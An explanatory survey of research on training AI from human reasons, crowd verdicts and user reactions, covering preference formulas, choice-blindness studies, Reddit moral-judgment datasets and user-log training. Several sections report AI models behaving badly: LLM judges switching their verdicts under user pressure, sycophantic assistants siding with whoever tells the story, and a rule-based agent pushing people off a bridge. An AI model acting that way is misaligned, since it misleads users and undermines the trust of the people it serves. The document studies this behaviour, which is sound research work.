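| 1, 1 | 88% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 12% | 33% | 8% |

The chosen set scores 2 points more under all three pairs, so the designer can't tell from the choice alone which pair is right. The reason makes the first pair about seven times as likely as the third. The buyer has never faced a choice between an 8K set with a thick frame and a thin set without 8K, and the reason raises the predicted chance of picking the 8K set from 50% to 69%.

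The chances in the third column come from a formula in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018):

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i |\Delta_i|}}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is how much the two options differ in feature $f$, and $\beta$ (1 in this example) is how reliably the person names the feature that mattered most. If the buyer never named the wrong feature, this one answer would rule out every pair of weights in which the frame counts for more than the resolution.

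Basu and colleagues had ten students teach a simulated car how to drive. Each student made 20 comparisons between drives, and another 20 in which they also named the feature most responsible for their preference, such as speed or distance to other cars. In ten new traffic situations, the students preferred the car that had learned from their reasons 74% of the time.

In a pilot study, people's comparisons were also more reliable when they had to name a feature, with an estimated $\beta$ of 5.65 instead of 1.6. At those values, if two drives differ by 0.5 in score, people would pick the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Thinking about features may have helped, but the algorithm also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which probably made them easier to compare.

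### Learning from what people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the features that a person doesn't mention. If the buyer mentions only the resolution, the method treats the frame as irrelevant to the choice. It then swaps the two frames and adds a second comparison, in which the buyer prefers a thick 8K set to a thin set without 8K. In this example, the added comparison changes the probabilities exactly as the formula does. If two options differ in six features and the person mentions one, the method can create 31 extra comparisons.

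People may not mention everything they care about. A buyer who got an 8K set for $500 instead of an ordinary one for $1,000 might say only "it has 8K". If the prices were then swapped, the data would record this buyer as willing to pay $1,000 for an 8K set when an ordinary one costs $500. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the values that appeared in the original pair, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

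In a test of the method, 36 people chose between mushrooms that differed in features such as colour and smell. Twelve people only compared mushrooms, twelve also compared every feature separately, and twelve did both and described which features mattered. The descriptions led to more accurate reward models from fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. The people who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of twelve.

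However, the researchers had told participants which features to value, so the study shows that people can report reasons they have been given. It doesn't show that people know their own reasons.

A designer can also choose the feature in advance. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those when comparing two movements. The algorithm assumes no other feature affected the answer, so a person who ignores the request will teach it something false.

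### Reasons in the training of language models

A language model can learn from reasons without a list of features, because it can be trained on the text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(\text{reason} \mid \text{prompt, both answers, choice})$$

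The new term trains the same model to explain the preference, with $\gamma$ setting how much this counts.

In one experiment, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to reach a 60% win rate against the model it started from, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the comparisons came with reasons, 3,000 were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. The model trained with reasons gave answers less than a fifth as long as the DPO model's. It learned faster from reasons that named general qualities such as clarity than from detailed ones, perhaps because general reasons apply to more examples.

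The content of the reasons mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each one belonged to a different example, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. They did not compare these models with ordinary DPO, so it's unclear from these results how bad a reason must be before it is worse than none.

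Models, not people, wrote all of these reasons. In the main experiments, the model being trained generated them after being told which answer was preferred. The reasons therefore can't add information about what the evaluators wanted beyond that preference, and they probably helped by drawing attention to differences the model could already describe. Reasons written by people could add such information, and one possible source is users' complaints in follow-up messages.

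The paper's theoretical argument doesn't establish how much people's reasons would add. Its bound on the error is tightest when the verdict almost completely determines the reason. But a verdict between two answers is a single bit, so such a reason would contain little more information than "the first is better".

### Criticising each step

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback on mathematics problems: whether the final answer was right, a complete reference solution, and a critique that followed the model's own solution step by step. To use the written feedback, they ran the same model with and without it. The advantage of each word $y_t$ is

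$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{problem, feedback, text so far}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{problem, text so far})$$

If a critique lowers the probability of a wrong number from 50% to 5%, that number has an advantage of −2.3. If it raises the probability of a correct number from 50% to 90%, the advantage is 0.59. Training then teaches the model to write as if it had seen the critique.

The table gives results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which tried each of 30 test problems 12 times.

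| Feedback | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Critique of each step | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The critique beat the reference solution by four problems when a problem counted as solved if the most common answer was correct, and by one when a single correct answer was enough. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result from any point in training, and they used the test problems to choose it, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

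Their explanation is still plausible. A reference solution uses different words and notation, so it lowers the probability of many correct steps, whereas the critique lowered it mainly where the reasoning went wrong.

A larger language model wrote the critiques with the reference solution in view. Its instructions were to copy correct steps word for word. When a critique only said that a step was correct, without repeating it, training discouraged that step. People rarely copy out everything they agree with, so a designer who used human critiques would need to insert the correct steps automatically.

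### Rules that a judge revises case by case

All these methods turn reasons into changes to a reward or a neural network. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes storing reasons as explicit rules that a person can read. A rule $X \to \varphi$ means that fact $X$ is a reason for duty $\varphi$, and some rules outrank others.

Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may stand on the bridge, where the robot could push them off, or fall into the water and drown. The robot works as follows:

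1. It checks which morally relevant facts hold, such as "someone is drowning" and "someone is on the bridge".
2. It finds the rules that apply, such as "drowning → rescue" and "on the bridge → wait".
3. If no action fulfils both duties, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks one at random if neither outranks the other.
4. It rules out all actions that would violate the chosen duty and selects the most useful of the rest.
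5. If a moral judge objects, it adds the judge's reason as a rule and ranks it above the rules it has just followed.

Suppose the robot waits at the bridge while someone drowns, and the judge says, "You should have rescued them, because they were drowning." The robot will then put rescue first whenever the same facts hold, wherever the people are. A penalty for waiting in that one case would not identify which facts made waiting wrong.

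Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built such an agent, using a program as the judge. The agent learned both rules and the ranking. In 1,000 test runs, it always delivered the package, and it rescued someone in all 631 runs when anyone fell in. It pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 runs when the two duties conflicted.

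A comparison agent, trained with rewards for rescues and penalties for pushing, pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. The ranking "rescue comes first" contains no information about how urgent a rescue is. Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge didn't know the odds either, but a judge who did know them could not express them in this system.

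The agent and the judge also differed on what the duty not to push people required. The judge thought it meant staying off an occupied bridge, while the agent's neural network had learned only to avoid collisions. Someone correcting such an agent might therefore keep repeating a reason that the agent had already accepted.

Two judges who rank the duties differently would cause another problem, because each rule would then outrank the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to language models. In the paper's example, a therapy assistant keeps a patient's location private despite a risk of self-harm, and an overseer objects that it should have reported a foreseeable danger. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system can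 learn from real overseers.

### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

These methods need people to give reasons that are true or at least useful. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes two well-known experiments that cast doubt on whether the reasons people give are true. In one, which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead cited differences they thought they saw between the pairs.

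In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated choice blindness by asking people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapping the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

Wu looked for choice blindness in the kind of task that produces data for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of each person's comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. In 91% of the 200 swaps, they didn't report anything wrong. Language models then sorted the justifications, and the results were checked manually.

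| What the person wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One person chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

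The 42 reasons in the third row are the clearest evidence of confabulation (sincerely inventing an explanation), because a feature of the rejected response can't be why someone preferred the other one. But more people apparently remembered what they had liked and described that, so the 91% figure greatly overstates how often people invented reasons. The 71 justifications that contained only general praise would be true of almost any good response, so they are nearly useless for training.

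Participants had little reason to object. They saw only one response on the page, and some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake. They also agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many choices were probably close. A buyer with a real need for 8K might be much quicker to notice a swap. But according to decision justification theory, a good justification reduces regret, so people judging their own real decisions would have an extra motive to find one.

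### Language models as judges

Wu also tested fifteen language models, released in 2024 and 2025, that might replace human evaluators. Each model compared two responses and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

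These models had an advantage over the human participants because their first answer was still in the conversation. When that answer gave a choice without an explanation, four models became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted the false attribution in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%. Six models hardly ever accepted it, with or without an explanation.

Most models were much worse at resisting pressure. When the researcher said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched its choice 91% of the time. Some of these switches may have been reasonable, since human evaluators often disagree about such pairs. But a judge that agrees so readily adds little to the opinion of the person asking, and any reason it then gives will support that person's choice.

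### What happens when labels are wrong

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered test comparisons, and with 30% it lost 4.5. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

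A good model should show some of this shrinkage. Suppose people prefer one response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. If 16% of the labels are then reversed at random, the labels will favor that response only 76% of the time, and the best-fitting difference will fall to about 1.15, with the preferred response still scoring higher.

The errors did affect decisions. Wu used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses, and a model trained on unaltered labels to check the result. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were reversed. With 50% reversed, there was no benefit, although the faulty model's scores for its chosen responses kept rising as the number of options grew. A designer who looked only at those scores would think the system was improving.

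The experiment doesn't show that ordinary human labels are this unreliable, because ordinary annotation doesn't swap them. Even in the study with people, the website recorded each choice before showing the wrong response. Someone who failed to notice the swap had still given a valid label, so the 91% is not an error rate for training data. Researchers could measure how unstable people's preferences are by showing them the same pairs again some weeks later, which Wu lists as future work.

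Choice blindness is a more direct problem for methods that train on the reasons. When people invent a reason, they can give the wrong explanation for a correct label. The results with shuffled reasons suggest that mismatched explanations can do a lot of harm. Invented reasons are more plausible than shuffled ones, though, so the harm may be smaller and harder to detect.

### Reasons as standards for future decisions

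A reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. An agent that learned from shoppers' choices of stockings would learn to put products on the right, while one that learned from their reasons would look for better stockings, which they would presumably prefer. Similarly, a buyer who really chose a television for its frame may still want an assistant to put resolution first.

This is a good defence of the robot on the bridge, because the judge only has to supply a rule worth following, but it defends the methods that use reasons to predict further choices less well. If the buyer really chose the thin frame, the formula and the swapped comparisons will both make the predictions worse.

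A standard should also stay the same when the options change. Someone who would praise whichever response they were shown, calling one thorough and the other short, has not given the agent a standard. Even a sound standard can be attached to the wrong example. Answers should be "specific and accurate", but a language model trained to give that as the reason for preferring the swapped answer about Lucifer would learn to call a false answer accurate.

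Giving a reason may also change what people want. Wu cites experiments in which researchers presented a face people had rejected as the one they had chosen, and people's later choices favoured that face. In other experiments Wu cites, researchers secretly reversed people's answers about politics, which shifted how they intended to vote. So an invented reason could predict later decisions well because the person has come to believe it. An assistant that misreported a user's past choices could create the preferences it was supposed to learn.

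Before training on a reason, a designer can test it by asking the person about a new case. If a buyer says "I chose it for the resolution", the designer could ask them to choose between the thick 8K set and the thin set without 8K. If they pick the thin one, resolution was probably not the main reason for their first choice, and the designer can ask whether they still want the assistant to put resolution first.

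## Learning from verdicts on other people's choices

People who explain their own choices may be defending them. Strangers have less reason to defend those choices, and they have judged many of them online. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe something they did in a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and often a reason. Most stories describe past conduct, so those users usually know at least part of what happened next.

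### Learning the whole vote

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built a training dataset from this forum. They collected 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts from late 2018 and early 2019, with a median of eight verdicts per story. They counted only direct replies to a story, to make the verdicts more independent, and recovered each story's original text because people sometimes edit their posts after reading the replies.

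| Who was in the wrong? | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|
| The author | 29.8% |
| The other person | 54.4% |
| Everybody | 4.8% |
| Nobody | 8.9% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

A simple method would keep only the most popular verdict on each story. Lourie and colleagues also trained models to predict how the votes divide. If $n_j$ of $N$ voters choose verdict $j$ and the model gives it a probability of $p_j$, the loss is

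$$-\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\log p_j$$

Suppose someone sells a friend a used television without mentioning that it lacks 8K. Six voters blame the seller, and four blame the friend for not asking.

| Predicted blame (seller, friend) | Loss on the full vote | Loss if only the majority counts |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 95%, 5% | 1.23 | 0.05 |

Training on the majority verdict gives the second model a lower loss for its confident prediction, even though people are divided on the question. Training on the full vote gives the first model the lower loss, but that loss is still 0.67 when its prediction is perfect, because nobody can predict how an individual voter will vote.

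Human disagreement therefore limits how well any model can score. To estimate the limit, Lourie and colleagues treated the votes on each story as a small sample of the whole community's opinion. Seven matching votes don't prove that everyone would agree, so they also used the pattern of votes across all the stories. They estimated the lowest achievable average loss at 0.742. The best model had a loss of 1.030, and giving all five verdicts equal probability results in a loss of 1.609.

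A guess that ignored the story and always predicted the percentages in the first table would score about 1.13, if popular and unpopular stories divide voters in similar ways. On that assumption, that model closed only about a quarter of the gap between this guess and the limit. It did much better on pairs of short phrases, where it closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing and the limit. For each pair, it had to predict which action people found less ethical, for example telling a mother and grandmother to quieten a toddler in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the stories were hard mainly because the models struggled to follow complicated events.

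Their best model could also separate its own uncertainty from the voters' disagreement. An ordinary prediction of 50% could mean that the voters will all agree but the model can't predict on which verdict, or that they will split evenly. This model instead outputs a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each verdict, and the predicted share of the vote is $\alpha_j / \sum_k \alpha_k$. The pairs (0.1, 0.1) and (50, 50) both predict 50%, but the first means the vote will probably be nearly unanimous one way or the other, and the second means it will probably split about evenly. An agent could reasonably look for more information in the first case, while in the second it would be wiser not to take sides.

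*Scruples* used language models that are now old, and later researchers have used the forum to test general-purpose chatbots. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 stories from the second half of 2024, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 from early 2025. Recent stories are useful for these tests because the chatbots are less likely to have seen them or their verdicts in training.

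### From verdicts to actions

A model that predicts verdicts can also influence what an agent does. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called ETHICS. One part trains models to recognise clearly wrong actions, using about 10,000 short scenarios written by paid workers and 11,000 longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them agreed. Models trained this way were poor at detecting controversy. Given a disputed story and a clear one, the best model was less certain about the disputed one only 69% of the time.

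Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used a model trained on this part of ETHICS as an "artificial conscience" for agents playing 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. The games often reward bad behaviour. When experts played them, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The moral model reads each possible action as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp", and gives it an immorality score $f(a)$. If the score is above a threshold, the agent subtracts 10 from the action's estimated value:

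$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \quad \text{if } f(a) > \tau$$

If stealing the lamp is worth 6 and asking for it is worth 4, a penalty of 10 lowers the value of stealing to −4, so the agent asks. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the game's reward after each immoral action, but the agent might still act immorally if doing so earned enough points.

To measure harm, a team of students spent six months marking immoral actions in the games' source code and grading them from 1 to 3, with theft graded 2 and murder 3. The table gives the average total per game session and shows the effect of replacing the moral model with the students' labels.

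| What guided the agent | Harm | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Game points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Moral model, lower reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Moral model, lower action value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Students' labels, lower reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Students' labels, lower action value | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The moral model reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) Using the students' labels instead removed nearly all the harm, so most of the harm that remained with the moral model came from its mistakes. But these agents completed less than 4% of the games. The experts who finished the games had an average harm score of 14.12, so an agent that got further might have to choose between doing harm and making progress.

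Later experiments did find a drawback. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used ten games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where annotators have labelled the available actions for deception, killing and other harms. They compared penalising an agent during training, much as in Jiminy Cricket, with their own method, which leaves a trained agent unchanged and mixes its choices with those of a moral classifier, whose share is $\alpha$.

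| Agent | Points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalised during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Mixed afterwards, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
| Mixed afterwards, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 |

The penalty during training removed about a third of the violations and reduced the score by 7%. Mixing removed slightly more, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ it reduced the score by nearly half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to mixing, because the last two rows average over agents that each avoided only one kind of violation. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent told to avoid killing killed about half as often as random play. Mixing also lets a designer change the rules without retraining, which would matter more in practice than it does in this table.

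### Asking about facts or about wrongdoing

Forum verdicts record whether someone was in the wrong. A designer might try to derive such verdicts from the MACHIAVELLI labels, which record whether an action involves deception, by applying a rule such as "deception is wrong". Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this approach produces harsher verdicts than asking people directly.

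The researchers invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if it had any banned feature. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people per group judged each one.

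The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, though logically the two methods should agree. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the first group what the judgements were about didn't remove it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation does harm. If a false accusation costs $c_A$ and a missed violation costs $c_M$, a judge should report a violation only when its probability is above

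$$\frac{c_A}{c_A + c_M}$$

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, someone should be at least 50% sure that a rule was broken before saying so. If a false accusation is twice as bad, this threshold rises to 67%. Someone who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large would then answer "yes" to "Is this dog large?" and "no" to "Does this dog break the rule against large dogs?"

Models trained on the factual labels were also too severe, wrongly reporting more violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomising 20 to 40% of the labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For online comments, training a small model on labels that directly judged violations raised accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the factual labels raised it by only 2.1%. A designer who wants an agent to avoid wrongdoing should therefore ask people directly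 about wrongdoing, although the difference could be smaller or reversed in other settings.

### Assistants compared with the crowd

People now bring the same kind of story to AI assistants. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 4,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and treated the top comment as the crowd's verdict. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The top comment blamed the poster, while GPT-4o praised their "intention to clean up".

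When the models could answer only "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", they cleared 44% of the posters whom the crowd had blamed and blamed 25% of those it had cleared. These two error rates were 52% and 5% for GPT-4o, and 18% and 47% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini looks much less sycophantic than GPT-4o if we count only the first error, but it blamed people more readily in general, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

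An assistant that disagrees with the crowd may have different standards, or it may side with whoever tells the story. To distinguish the two, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 stories whose writers the crowd had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's side. Across eleven models, assistants told both sides they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. Results can also depend on whether researchers use a model's chat interface or its API, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).

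These answers can affect what people do about a conflict. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real past conflict with an assistant. Those whose assistant took their side felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

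The crowd's replies can help correct an assistant. *ELEPHANT* used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to offer emotional validation where human commenters had done so and to withhold it where they hadn't. Before training, the model validated blamed posters 58 percentage points more often than the commenters did, and afterwards it did so 3 points less often than they did. The same approach failed to make the model challenge a poster's assumptions, perhaps because that requires finding what is wrong with the story rather than changing the tone.

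### One narrator and a self-selected jury

Each story on the forum is told by only one of the people involved. In an example from *Scruples*, the poster shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and a friend called this rude. All seven voters found the salesman in the wrong without hearing his account. Voters seldom object to hearing only one side, and only 2.1% of the verdicts in the corpus were requests for more information.

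One-sided storytelling also complicates the test with rewritten stories, because a fair judge who hears only one sympathetic account at a time could clear both people without flattering either. But it can't explain all of the result, since the models read the same stories and their rates still ranged from 15% to 68%. For training, the problem is that verdicts depend on how the story is told, so a model may learn which ways of telling a story win sympathy. Designers of AI agents can partly avoid this by showing judges a full log of what the agent did instead of the agent's own account.

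The voters are also self-selected, so a bias they share won't average out, even across the more than 7 million verdicts behind *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026). The paper cites research in which male and older posters were more likely to get negative responses. Models can make such biases worse. In the 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, models were better than average at recognising wrongdoing by posters who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more often cleared guilty posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend.

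*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, and that researchers should state whose values they are measuring. This is a fair criticism of any claim that a model has learned "human" morality from Reddit. It matters less for clear cases, where communities may agree more. For example, annotators from India agreed with the ETHICS labels on 93.9% of the commonsense questions.

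### Blame doesn't rank the options

Judging who is to blame is different from judging whether an action was right. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) gives the forum's definitions, in which "not the asshole" means that the poster is not to blame and the other person is. Suppose a roommate keeps stealing food, and the poster throws the roommate's laundry out into the rain. Voters may clear the poster because the roommate behaved worse. An agent rewarded according to that verdict would learn that throwing out laundry is acceptable, although talking to the roommate would have been better.

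An agent has to compare the actions available in one situation, which is what the advantage $A(s,a)$ measures. Forum voters compare two people instead. *Scruples* also includes comparisons between actions described in short phrases, but it pairs them at random, so they can come from unrelated situations, such as quietening a toddler and garnishing someone's eggs. A designer could get closer to an advantage by asking voters what the post's author should have done, or by extracting this from the reasons in their comments.

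The options also change when the agent is a machine. Voters may excuse someone for ignoring a friend's messages after a long shift, but an assistant doesn't get tired. They may blame someone for reading a partner's email, which an assistant may have been asked to do. The Jiminy Cricket agents had a simple form of this problem, because their moral model scored every action as if a person had written "I" in front of it, with no information about the situation. People also tend to judge machines more by their outcomes, so a person and a machine might get different verdicts even when the situation is fully described. Designers would need to collect new verdicts on what agents did, from people who can see the agents' permissions and alternatives, rather than just reuse a forum's verdicts on people.

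## What users of AI assistants say and do afterwards

Users already judge AI agents' work without being asked. They complain in their next message, undo an edit, press a thumbs-up button or stop coming back. Some of these reactions come within seconds, and others depend on what happened after the user relied on the answer.

### Rereading an answer in the light of the reply

A complaint often tells a model enough to fix its answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this to train the model itself:

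1. The model answers a prompt, and the user replies.
2. The same model reads the prompt again with the user's reply attached. It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how likely it would now have been to write each word of the old one.
3. Training raises the probability of words that became more likely and lowers the probability of words that became less likely.

This is Kara and Ersoy's method with the user's reply in place of a critique. If the model gives word $i$ a probability of $p_i$ without the reply and $q_i$ with it, the word's advantage is

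$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The update then works as in COACH, with $A_i$ as the trainer's feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model first gave "YES" a probability of 80% and the comma after it 50%, and that with the complaint added to its context, these become 96% and 1%. The advantages are log(0.96/0.8) = 0.18 and log(0.01/0.5) = −3.9, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely and continuing after it much less likely.

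The method works only if the model treats the user's reply as advice. If the model only inferred which answers tend to come before "I said YES or NO only", it would make wordy answers more likely, because they provoke that complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues label the reply as a future message and tell the model to use it as a guide.

They trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, containing about 50,000 replies, with ChatGPT models. The table gives scores before and after training for three of the four trained models. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

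| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
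| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Across the four models, 15 of the 20 scores rose, though mostly by less than three points. The clearest loss was on hard prompts for the smallest model, which may have been worse at working out what the replies implied. The gains seem to come from the users' replies, because training the same small model only to copy the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

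The main experiment used conversations that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of the original collection. With a random sample instead (third row), the gains were smaller and the score on hard prompts fell, but the model did not collapse. When a user's reply is unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the advantages are close to zero.

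A user's reply can mislead even when it is about the answer. In another example, the user asks the assistant to rewrite an email in a formal tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative advantages. This is right if the user wanted a formal email all along. But if the user liked the first draft and needed a second version for someone else, training penalizes a good answer.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 replies. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it would adapt just as readily to a user who wanted evasive or unsafe answers, because the formula doesn't distinguish good requests from bad ones.

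### Turning logs into ratings and predictions

Other researchers first convert replies into explicit labels. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that people who read 300 conversations found 101 pieces of feedback. An automatic method then extracted over 170,000 pieces from a million conversations. That is about half as many per conversation, so the method may have missed many. A model trained on this feedback beat the original model in up to 79% of test cases.

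*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a system that turns each complaint into a rule and rewrites the answer to follow it. The rules have to be instructions about what to do rather than what to avoid. The system may extract no rule when a user is satisfied and suggests nothing, so it learns mainly from people who want something changed.

It is unclear how much these labels add. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on users' feedback improved results on MTBench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. A strong model that used the feedback to rewrite a weak model's answer didn't necessarily do better than one that answered the question afresh. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues instead that feedback contains information language models can't detect. If so, tests judged by a language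 model could miss some of the benefit. Asking the original users to compare the old and new answers would be a better test.

A logged reply also can't be used to grade a different answer. Suppose an assistant lists three televisions and the buyer replies, "But which one has 8K?" If a new version of the assistant names the 8K set straight away, the buyer would never have sent that reply. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, write the problem as

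$$p(Y \mid X, A) \ne p(Y \mid X, A')$$

where $X$ is the conversation so far, $A$ the logged answer, $A'$ the new one and $Y$ whether the user's next reaction is positive. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it only adjusts the words of the answer that the user saw.

Zhao and Jiang, who work at ByteDance, instead had a language model predict the user's reaction to the logged answer. The model follows written instructions, and a second model edits them after wrong predictions. An edit is kept only if it improves accuracy on conversations held back for testing. The finished instructions include the rule that "OK" might mean only that the user has received the message.

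Predictions were right more than 75% of the time on data where half the reactions were positive. Zhao and Jiang may have used the same conversations to choose the edits and to measure the result, which would make this figure somewhat too high. They did not test whether the instructions lead to better answers. An assistant trained to get positive predictions would write answers unlike the logged ones, and the predictor might be much less accurate on those.

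### Edits that users keep and messages that they love

Users' actions can be a better signal than what they write. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its programming agent, Composer, on users' reactions. In a cycle that takes about five hours, the team collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the result. In a comparison with live users, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

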